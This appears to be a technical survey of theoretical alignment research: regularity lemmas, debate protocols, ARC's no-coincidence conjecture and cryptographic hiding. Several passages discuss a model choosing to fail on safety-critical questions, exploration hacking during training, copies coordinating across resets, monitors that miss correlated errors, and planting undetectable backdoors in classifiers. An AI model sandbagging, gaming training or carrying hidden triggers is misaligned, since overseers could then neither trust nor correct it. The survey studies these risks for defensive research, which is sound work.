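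Functions with many possible outputs are harder still. An output of ℓ bits can take 2^ℓ values, and according to *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025), the complexity of multicalibration must grow exponentially with the number of possible values. This would be prohibitive for a language model, which chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. The paper proves an enhanced regularity lemma with a guarantee stronger than the original lemma's but weaker than multicalibration, and with complexity that grows only polynomially with the number of possible values.

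### Finding a test that fails

The lemma guarantees that h exists, but the procedure has to find a failing test at each step. The simplest way is to try every test in turn, estimating its value from samples. This is infeasible for many collections. For example, for 100 input bits, F could contain one test per subset, which checks whether an odd number of the bits in that subset are 1. Each test takes at most 100 steps, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

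Algorithms for multiaccuracy therefore usually assume access to a weak agnostic learner, a procedure that finds a somewhat useful test whenever a good one exists. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan warn that learning h from samples may be computationally hard even when g belongs to F. In that case a simple, perfect estimate exists, but it may be impossible to find in a reasonable time.

Ordinary linear regression on the tests gives a multiaccurate estimate, which standard machine learning software can then calibrate. Dwork and Tankala cite a 2024 result that goes further, showing that a neural network with the smallest possible squared error for its size is automatically multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes. If the network weren't multicalibrated, a somewhat larger one could have noticeably lower error, and this can happen only so many times because squared error can't fall below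 zero. But the result assumes that training finds the best network of a given size, which it may not do.

The procedure needs samples of g, so it is not a mechanistic estimate. Its guarantee covers only the distribution the samples came from. It would miss the change on day 50 in Xu's example.

Rare failures can also fit within the tolerance. Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in a million, and h predicts that it never will. A test that selects exactly the harmful prompts has a value of 0.000001. With ε = 0.01, h passes this test even though it is wrong about every prompt selected. Detecting the error would require an ε below one in a million, which would raise the limit on the number of updates above 250 billion.

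A smaller tolerance or a larger F would address some of these failures but require more computation. Neither would rule out a pattern that only a test outside F can detect.

### Small circuits on top of heuristic functions

The estimate h consists of a small circuit that adds, subtracts and clips numbers, on top of tests whose inner workings the proof does not use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, proposes studying AI systems that people understand only at a similar level. Its research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, calls this problem "small circuits on top of heuristic functions".

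Future interpretability research may reveal how the main parts of a model fit together without explaining each part. For example, researchers might learn that a model refuses a request when one part classifies it as dangerous and another does not classify it as fiction. The top-level circuit would be an AND gate and a NOT gate. The two classifiers would be heuristic functions, which researchers could run and test but not fully explain.

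AISI hopes that this model will help establish when interpretability tools can be trusted. It notes that similar models have worked well in research on privacy and statistical fairness, and cites prover-estimator debate as a use in alignment. Its open questions include which AI safety problems fit the model, and whether hidden triggers would be easier to detect in such systems because most encryption needs large circuits. AISI does not report results on these questions in the agenda.

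The regularity lemma is one way to construct such a description. If F contains the functions researchers can already identify inside a model, the lemma gives a small circuit, built from those functions, that matches the model's average behaviour to within ε on every group of inputs the functions select. This match does not show that the model works the same way, because very different circuits can have similar outputs. AISI's proposal starts instead from a circuit that researchers have found in the model.

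Knowing the correct top-level circuit may not be enough to estimate how often a system fails. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if either of two classifiers flags a request, and each classifier misses 5% of harmful requests. The monitor misses 0.25% of harmful requests if the classifiers' misses are independent, but 5% if both miss the same requests. The circuit is a single OR gate in both cases, so the difference comes from how the classifiers' errors are related. AISI lists a version of this difficulty, how to tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent, as a separate open problem.

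## Can debate training hold a model's estimates to its full reasoning?

A model may answer quickly even when a full justification would take thousands of steps. Debate is a proposed method for training such a model when no person could check all the steps. In the original 2018 version by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. The defender splits its claim into smaller claims, and the attacker picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge, and the system that the person sides with gets the reward. The method works only if the attacker can find the flaw in a false argument.

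### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An attacker may have good reason to think that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. Suppose a claim rests on 100 steps, all of which must be true, and each step seems 99% likely. If the steps are independent, the claim is true with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The answer changes if they are not independent. If exactly one step is false and nobody knows which, each step is still 99% likely to be true, but the claim is certainly false. If the steps can only fail together, the claim is 99% likely. In every case the steps are equally likely to be true, so the attacker has no basis for choosing one to challenge, and a random choice finds a single flaw one time in 100.

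Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is composite without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could also factor the number.

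A judge might see through this example, because proving that the fast test works is much easier than factoring. The problem was harder to avoid in debates between people about physics. Barnes and Christiano could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. By doing this many times, a debater with a wrong answer gathers enough false assumptions to support it, without needing to know which ones are false.

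Judges can't reject every long argument in which each step matters, because honest arguments can have that form too. Two honest arguments from these debates already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure, which is probably too much to ask. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may only be able to trust arguments in which a random search would find a flaw. Such an argument is either small or remains correct unless many of its steps fail.

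### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the opponent an easier job. A prover proposes an answer, and an estimator gives the probability that the answer is right. Each round then has five steps:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims and states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
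2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. A random draw from these probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and a fixed rule turns the result into a verdict on the current claim.
4. The prover gains or loses according to that verdict, and the estimator gets the opposite amount.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

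In the last round, a human verdict replaces the random draw. In each round, the prover's payoff is the stake multiplied by a(v − p). Here p is the estimator's earlier probability, v is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 otherwise, and a is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9, then gives the subclaims probabilities that together imply 0.5 for the claim. A prover that chose "too high" gains 0.4 times the stake on average.

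In the 100-step argument, one step is false and neither side can find it. The estimator gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 0.99. These numbers are consistent as long as the estimator also specifies that exactly one step is false. The prover picks a step and bets that its estimate is too low or too high, for a stake of 1, and a person judges the step. If the prover chooses "too low", it gains 0.01 in 99% of cases and loses 0.99 in the other 1%, which averages to zero. Choosing "too high" also averages to zero. The prover can expect to gain only if it can tell the false step from the others.

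The estimator can therefore work without the truth about each step, as long as its probabilities satisfy outcome indistinguishability with the prover as the distinguisher. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct these probabilities much like the estimate in the regularity lemma, by correcting them whenever the prover's choices reveal a pattern in the errors.

This construction calls the prover's strategy, so the estimator can use anything the prover can work out. In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving acknowledged that this fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model. Such a prover might find flaws that the estimator cannot.

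### Stable arguments

An estimator can also be dishonest. When a true claim rests on 100 true steps, it could give the claim a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 0.99, as before. An honest prover would choose "too low" for one of the steps, but would gain only 0.01 even though the estimate for the claim was completely wrong.

A condition called stability limits this kind of cheating. A decomposition is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities change the claim's probability by at most ρε. When all 100 steps must be true, ρ is 100, because errors of 1% in each step can add up to 100%.

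*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a much lower ρ, in which a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it. If 66 of 99 papers support the claim, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, 0.66 are wrong on average, so the chance that 17 or more are wrong is at most 3.9%, however their errors are related. Here ρ is about 3.9.

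The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. If the estimator misstates the probability of a claim, its probabilities for the subclaims may be inconsistent with that estimate, and the prover receives a reward immediately. Otherwise, some subclaim must have an error at least 1/ρ as large as the original. The prover pursues that subclaim, and the higher stake makes up for the smaller error. Eventually the estimator's own probabilities or a human verdict will expose the misstatement.

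The main theorem gives a guarantee for each side. Let d be the number of rounds.

- Suppose the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in some decomposition, and this decomposition is ρ-stable, with each condition failing on at most a fraction γ of questions. Then an honest prover earns an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on all but a fraction 2γ of questions, however powerful the estimator is.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a tolerance. For questions of n bits, this estimator is a circuit with about q × 2³ᑫ × nd²/η² gates, each of which may call the prover.

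A prover that is right 80% of the time can therefore earn only about 80% of the honest payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. If each condition fails on at most a fraction ε of questions, and η and the players' departures from optimal play are small enough, the prover is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of questions.

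The second guarantee does not require stability. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol may reject it and so not be useful on that question, but it can be safe there because false claims still do badly.

The original 2025 theorem relied on (ε, ρ)-stability, which required that changing each subclaim's probability given the truth of the earlier subclaims by less than ε would change the claim's probability by less than ρε, with ρ below 1. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the theorem caused by using these conditional probabilities. They joined the paper as authors, and its July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

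The size of the estimator limits how many subclaims the prover can use at once. The factor 2³ᑫ is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The prover would have to split the 100-step argument into smaller groups, such as pairs over seven rounds. But each pair in which both subclaims must be true has a ρ of 2, which multiplies to 128 over seven rounds, so grouping doesn't make the argument more stable.

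### Random checks

The theorem shows that a small estimator exists but gives no practical way to find it. Each correction in the proof uses the true answers to the subclaims, which may take exponential time to compute. AISI suspects that this is unavoidable and lists proving or disproving it as an open problem. In actual training, the estimator would have to learn good probabilities from its rewards. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating it several times for each update to the prover, so that it stays close to its best reply to the prover.

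Li and colleagues avoid the difficulty with a protocol that needs no probability estimates. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent calculates ρ for this argument, and the prover loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with weights that depend on how much each subclaim matters, and the process repeats. If the prover's answer is false, the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim each time, so over d levels it exposes the prover with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

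The table applies this to debates with three levels.

| When the claim is true | ρ | Guaranteed chance of exposing a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 subclaims are true | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Most of 99 are true, and the prover claims 50 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Most of 99 are true, and the prover claims 66 | 3.9 | About 1 in 59 |

In the last case, about 270 debates would expose a false answer with 99% probability. Each debate needs only one human verdict, whereas the full argument has almost a million final claims. In the first case, reaching the same probability takes about 4.6 million debates.

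This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees cover each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol needs roughly ρᵈ human verdicts if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only the verdicts and no knowledge of how people reach them.

The limit is close to what Barnes and Christiano found in human debates. Long arguments in which every step matters still take too much work to check, even when they are correct. In the discussion with Irving, Barnes said that prover-estimator debate does not solve the original examples. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated, so the difficulty was always to accept honest arguments that are long and depend on every step.

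Removing one of the debaters leads to a similar restriction. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They design protocols in which a single untrusted prover convinces a much weaker verifier. One type works if the final answer stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. If the answer stays the same with errors in up to 1% of them, the most efficient version needs on the order of 100 human judgements, provided the prover can't break the cryptography. If a single wrong judgement could change the answer, the verifier may have to check them all.

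### Evidence and human judges

Most real arguments contain at least one step that everything else depends on. For example, a researcher might interpret a vague question and then collect ten pieces of evidence. The conclusion may survive a few errors in the evidence, but a wrong interpretation makes all the evidence irrelevant. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that everyone knows the correct result of such steps. AISI considers this assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

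A prover can make other steps more stable by collecting several pieces of evidence for each and taking a majority vote. If five pieces are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If all five come from the same faulty dataset, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Asking people for more verdicts on the evidence cannot establish independence, which depends on where the evidence came from. Wrongly assuming independence affects safety as well as usefulness, because the vote may then confirm a false claim.

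People also make systematic errors. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined judges who always find negative-sounding claims improbable. A prover writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so it could steer the debate towards claims that people misjudge. Irving proposes assuming that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. A protocol would then look for cases where errors on those questions could change the answer, and report uncertainty.

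Wrong verdicts can also do disproportionate harm during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must infer the judge's standards from the verdicts. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels lead to roughly k mistakes plus a smaller term. The paper constructs debate problems in which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is right, but every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. Ignoring constant factors, 100 wrong verdicts could cause around 1,000 mistakes when d is 10.

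They also give examples in which opposing debaters never learn the correct answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Training may therefore fail to find a winning honest strategy even when one exists.

Some experiments support debate more generally. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training makes models less likely to exploit flaws in rewards based on AI feedback. But UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (May 2025) points out that most earlier experiments used a single dataset and simple protocols with few levels. Such experiments provide little evidence about whether long arguments are stable. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even honest debaters may cause harm by disclosing information in the transcript that they should have withheld.

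### Failures that a model might choose

The equilibrium theorem limits how many answers are wrong but not which ones. Suppose a model answers a million questions with an error rate of 0.1%, and 100 of the questions are critical to safety. If the 1,000 errors fall at random, there is about a 90% chance that all 100 critical answers are right. A model that could choose where to fail could get all 100 wrong with the same error rate.

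UK AISI raises this worry about learning-theory guarantees in general. Such guarantees typically specify a success rate of 1 − ε and rest on the assumption that the remaining failures are random draws from the data, but a sufficiently capable model might control those failures. Li and colleagues' guarantee for each question offers some protection while people keep running debates and judging them correctly. It does not cover answers that a trained model later gives without a debate.

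UK AISI's safety case sketch therefore assumes that every remaining error has the worst possible outcome. It covers only settings in which serious harm would require many bad actions. In its example, an AI system does research in an offline data centre. Staff reset the data centre after each task and use the resulting paper only if it passes several separate debates. Training also continues during use to keep the error rate from rising.

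UK AISI itself points out gaps in the sketch. Copies of the system might coordinate across tasks despite the resets. During training, a debater might deliberately avoid strategies that would earn high rewards, so that training does not reinforce them. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and does not yet know how to rule it out. It also had no evidence that the arguments would be stable.

### Honest but wrong

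In debate theorems, correct answers earn the reward, but an honest model can be wrong. When nobody can determine the right answer to a question, the theorems give no guarantee about what a model will say. AISI would like a theorem that at least guarantees the model gives its real best guess, and hopes this guarantee would need less stability and less computation.

Its draft definition uses small circuits that can call the model. The model is honest if no such circuit can tell its correct runs from its incorrect ones with an advantage over chance of more than a constant times ε. If a model sometimes gets harvest forecasts wrong, its errors are honest as long as nothing it can easily compute separates the good forecasts from the bad ones. If a model deliberately gives wrong answers about computer security, a circuit could find those errors by using the model to identify each question's topic.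 A model that fails only on critical questions needs some way to recognise them, and a small circuit might be able to use the same method.

The draft leaves some details open. If only one run in a million is wrong, a circuit that labels every run "correct" is almost always right, so the test would have to give equal total weight to correct and incorrect runs. The definition may also be too strict for yes-or-no answers. An honest model is usually more confident in some answers than others, and a circuit could use the model's stated confidence to guess which answers are wrong. Letting the model answer with probabilities would remove this problem, because it would no longer have to give the same answer when it is 60% sure as when it is 99% sure.

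## Does every surprising regularity have a short explanation?

A heuristic estimator can take account of a relation only after someone supplies an argument about it. ARC's programme therefore depends on such arguments existing. If a network behaved in a very surprising way for no reason, no advice π could help an estimator predict it. Mathematicians often assume this doesn't happen in their subject.

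### Reasons for coincidences

The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925, which is less than a trillionth away from a whole number. If it were equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers, as numbers built from π, e and square roots usually seem to be, the chance of coming this close would be around one in a trillion. Number theorists can explain the closeness by expanding e^(π√163) as a series that begins with 640,320³ + 744, which is a whole number, and whose remaining terms are tiny.

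A simpler case is (1 + √2)³⁰, which is also within a few trillionths of a whole number. Adding (1 − √2)³⁰ cancels every term containing √2 and leaves a whole number, and (1 − √2)³⁰ is only about 0.000000000003.

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, proposes a no-coincidence principle, which holds that if "an apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He uses it to explain why mathematicians believe that π is normal, meaning that every sequence of digits appears in it as often as it would in random digits. When he wrote, they were far from a proof and could not even rule out that all the digits are 0 or 1 from some point on. But by his principle a bias would need a reason, and nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that shows up within the first million digits. Calculations of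 62.8 trillion digits have found no bias.

On this view, "π is almost certainly normal" means that the kind of reason that would stop π from being normal is rare. Such a judgement can be mistaken. For example, someone who had never seen the decimal expansion of e^(π√163) might bet that it isn't close to a whole number, but it is.

A regularity can have a short explanation that is not a proof. Among the primes up to 100, 13 leave remainder 3 on division by 4 and only 11 leave remainder 1. This lead, called Chebyshev's bias, persists in a certain sense among larger primes. Heuristically, the two classes should balance when the count also gives some weight to squares of primes. The squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, so the primes in that class must be slightly scarcer. The known proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson noted that Anthropic proved one of them,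 the generalised Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

The principle rests on experience, which may be a biased sample because mathematicians choose what to study and remember the coincidences they managed to explain. Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 90*, calls the principle an unprovable belief that most mathematicians take for granted. Gowers limits a closely related principle to sufficiently natural statements. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) draws on his account to argue that complexity theory makes the usual picture of mathematical proof look unreasonable.

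### A version for circuits

*A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) presents a precise version that ARC formulated in 2023. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. A NOT gate is reversible, but an AND gate is not, because three of its four possible inputs give 0. A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits also has 3n output bits and rearranges the 2³ⁿ possible strings.

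Call an input a match if it ends in n zeros and the circuit's output for it also ends in n zeros. The outrageous coincidence is a circuit with no matches. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with no matches, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
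- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The verifier V outputs 1 to accept the circuit. The conjecture requires only that a suitable π exists, not that V can find it.

When n is 3, the circuit has 9 bits and 512 possible inputs, of which 64 end in three zeros. In a random circuit, each of these 64 has about a 1 in 8 chance of producing an output that also ends in three zeros, so about 8 should match. If the outputs were independent, the chance of no matches would be (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 0.0002. A truly random rearrangement of the 512 strings never repeats an output, which lowers the chance to about 0.0001.

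For a random rearrangement, the expected number of matches is 2ⁿ, and the chance of none is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, each drawn from the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits. When n is 20, there are at most about 10^(70,000) such circuits, and the chance that a random rearrangement has no matches is about 10^(−455,000). If circuits behaved like random rearrangements, every one of them should have at least one match.

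Yet some circuits have no matches. For example, a circuit that applies NOT to every bit turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones. Here the circuit's layout explains why there are no matches. The conjecture implies that every circuit without matches has some feature that V can detect when given a short string.

ARC chose reversible circuits after simpler versions failed. The original version used ordinary circuits with one output bit, and the coincidence was that a circuit output 1 on every input. But deep random circuits often give the same output whatever the input, so this is hardly a coincidence. V could also do well without advice by trying a few inputs. In the reversible version, sampling is useless for large n, since even in a typical circuit only one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs is a match.

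### Why the verifier may make mistakes

Deciding whether a reversible circuit has no matches is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in coNP. Given any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit whose 3n bits are split into three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The reversible circuit leaves all three blocks unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input with z = 000…0 is then a match exactly when D(x) = 1. The reversible circuit therefore has no matches exactly when D outputs 0 on every input, and checking this is a standard coNP-hard problem.

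If V never accepted a circuit that has a match, its advice would be a short certificate that a circuit has no matches. By the construction above, every "yes" answer to a coNP problem would then have a short certificate, so NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists and ARC doubt that NP equals coNP.

The 99% condition removes this consequence because V is allowed to be wrong about unusual circuits. For example, V could accept every circuit that visibly has the x, y, z construction, whatever D does. Random circuits almost never have that construction, so these mistakes use up almost none of the permitted 1%.

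Neyman gives an example in which V should probably make mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of a match, meaning that the output also ends in n zeros. One match is expected, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. There may be no short way to tell which of these circuits have no matches, so V would accept them all, including those with matches. The advice "the first n bits do nothing" shows that having no matches would be unsurprising, but does not prove that there are none.

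This makes V similar to a proof checker for heuristic arguments, and finding a suitable V would be a step towards formalising them. However, the conjecture doesn't guarantee that V would work like this, since its advice might not describe structure in any natural way. A short π might also be hard to find, because trying every string of a given length takes exponential time.

### Arguments for and against

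ARC has some encouraging evidence from small cases. Neyman reports that when researchers randomly sampled small reversible circuits with no matches, it was immediately obvious from each circuit why it had none. This evidence is limited because a small circuit has little room for a complicated reason, and the conjecture is about what happens as circuits grow.

ARC also proved a no-coincidence principle in a simpler setting, described in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Its researchers took three groups of n points and connected points in different groups at random, each with probability around 1/√n. With 10,000 points per group, this gives about 3 million connections and a million triangles. A network with well over 10 million triangles would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC found a verifier that accepts every such network, given suitable advice, and almost no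 random ones. It runs in time proportional to the number of connections, which matters because a slower program could just count the triangles. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents. ARC thinks the principle holds here for a fairly uninteresting reason, so the result provides little evidence about circuits, which can have much more complicated structure.

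Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to Neyman. One reason to doubt it is that many facts about computations seem to have no explanation shorter than the computation itself. For example, there may be no shorter way to explain why a small program stops after exactly 100 steps than to go through the steps. Logicians have also proved that some short, true statements have only extremely long proofs. The research notebook *refuting NCP* predicts that the principle will hold for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general.

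ARC's Jacob Hilton replies that the principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to arise by chance, given the number of places where they could occur. For example, ten bits can describe 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of some property, about ten will have it, and nobody should expect a reason for each. By contrast, the chance that a circuit has no matches is so small that, for large n, luck should not produce even one such circuit of the relevant size. The point about long proofs is also weaker if the verifier accepts heuristic arguments.

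These replies don't settle the matter. The estimate of e^(−2ⁿ) comes from modelling a circuit as a random rearrangement, but a circuit is a short description and may depart from randomness in ways nobody has catalogued. The conjecture requires a single polynomial-time V that handles every such departure. Deliberately obfuscated circuits are less of a threat to the conjecture than they might seem, since π could include how the circuit was obfuscated.

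In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Glauber De Bona examined how much depends on the 99% figure. Suppose V wrongly accepts 1% of the circuits that have matches. A match and the advice that led V to accept together form a short certificate of each error. Whether V is wrong about C is therefore a question in NP, and a standard procedure converts it into the question of whether another circuit, C′, has a match. A stricter verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and C′.

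If C has no matches, V is right about it, so C′ has no matches either and both pass. If V is wrong about C, then C′ has a match, and V may reject it. De Bona assumes V does so at least some fixed fraction of the time. If the fraction is a half, ten rounds reduce the error rate from 1% to about 0.001%.

Each round also makes the verifier slower, and De Bona's upper bound on its running time may grow exponentially with 1/ε, where ε is the error rate. If the time grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), ε could be smaller than one over the number of circuits. The verifier would then never be wrong, and NP would equal coNP. De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false. ARC's researchers found the amplified version plausible but saw no clear reason why the extra assumption should hold.

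### Wide neural networks

ARC cares about neural networks rather than reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for random networks that could replace reversible circuits in the conjecture. A network's outputs on different inputs would have to be nearly independent, because otherwise a pattern across many inputs could seem surprising when it isn't.

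Whether a deep random network treats nearly all inputs alike depends on its activation function. Suppose two inputs give a neuron values with correlation 0.5 across random choices of the weights. With ReLU, the correlation rises to 0.61 in the next layer, then to 0.68 and 0.74, and eventually approaches 1, so the network treats nearly all inputs alike. If we subtract 0.40 from the output of each ReLU, the correlation instead falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and eventually approaches 0.

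The Hermite expansion explains the difference. If aₘ is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree m in the expansion of the activation function σ, a correlation of k in one layer becomes

(a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²]

in the next, where z is a standard Gaussian. The constant a₀, the mean of σ(z), is 0.40 for ReLU, so even uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 one layer later. If a₀ is 0, uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated, and partly correlated ones drift apart.

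Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation decays exponentially with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero on Gaussian inputs. Tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, meets this condition. ReLU and the similar GeLU meet it only after a shift. The theorem assumes that the network has no biases, that the scale of the weights keeps each neuron's variance constant, and that no input is a multiple of another.

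The result relies on an approximation for wide networks that ignores small terms. For most activation functions, the width must also grow exponentially with the depth. At a given size, these networks are therefore further from random behaviour than reversible circuits. The dependence between outputs shrinks only as a power of the width, whereas William Gay and others have proved that it is exponentially small for random reversible circuits.

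Dunbar and Aaronson then state a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of −1s and 1s gives an all-negative output. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

As stated, though, the coincidence is too common. Each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs behave independently, about 37% of networks have none. A verifier cannot accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks. One could repair this by checking only half of the output positions. With n = 20, about 1,000 inputs would then give negative values in all ten positions, and having none would be an outrageous coincidence. The mathematics of the activation functions is unaffected.

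### Status in December 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of ARC's conjecture. A refutation would also prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ, which is still an open question. If NP equalled coNP, a verifier that is never wrong would exist, and the conjecture would be true, since random circuits nearly always have matches.

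Neyman also suspects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has no matches by chance. Even without a proof, researchers could still find a specific verifier that seems to work.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model refuted a different ARC conjecture, that mechanistic estimators can always do strictly better than sampling. ARC's researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on it. They now consider this a mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. The counterexample does not bear on reversible circuits.

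ARC has not worked directly on the no-coincidence conjecture for some time, but its confidence in its research agenda depends partly on the conjecture being true. Neyman wrote that if the conjecture were refuted, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

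## Can a systematic error be hidden from every efficient test?

ARC's no-coincidence conjecture requires that a short explanation exists, but not that anyone can find it. Cryptography depends on functions with a short explanation, a secret key, that outsiders cannot find in a reasonable time.

### An error that only the key-holder can predict

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key K and an input x, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Suppose K and x each have n bits, and the output F_K(x) is a single bit. Anyone who knows K can calculate this bit quickly. People who don't know K can ask for the output on any inputs they choose, but no polynomial-time test can use the answers to tell F_K from a function whose outputs are independent coin flips. More precisely, for a random key, the test's advantage over guessing shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power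 of n.

Let F_K(x) be the true answer to some question about x, and let the quick estimate be 1/2 for every x. The estimate is always off by 1/2, and someone with the key can predict the direction of every error. Without the key, no efficient test can find a pattern in the errors. If f(x)(F_K(x) − 1/2) averaged 0.01 for some efficient test f, the average measured over 40,000 random inputs would typically be within 0.0025 of 0.01. For a function made of coin flips, it would typically be within 0.0025 of zero. We could therefore use f to distinguish F_K from a random function, which the definition rules out.

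If a heuristic estimator received the key as its advice π, all the errors would disappear. A 128-bit key would account for 2¹²⁸ of them.

The example is consistent with the regularity lemma. For each key, a small circuit with that key built in can predict every error, so an estimate of 1/2 fails if the tests include that circuit. The lemma then guarantees that a better estimate exists, but nobody without the key can find it efficiently.

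Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. If one-way functions exist, P does not equal NP, but proving that P does not equal NP would not prove that one-way functions exist.

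This example hides the pattern from people who see only inputs and outputs, but someone with the program for F_K could read the key in its code. Showing that structure can also be hidden from someone who can read a network's weights requires stronger results.

### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

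"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, every classifier has a backdoored version that is hard to tell apart from the original. Someone who can only query the two models cannot efficiently find even one input on which they differ. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help anyone make new ones without the secret key.

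Their other main result is stronger but covers only two simple kinds of network. No efficient test can tell a backdoored network of these kinds from a clean one, even with access to all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices, or about finding a hidden cluster in a random graph, are hard.

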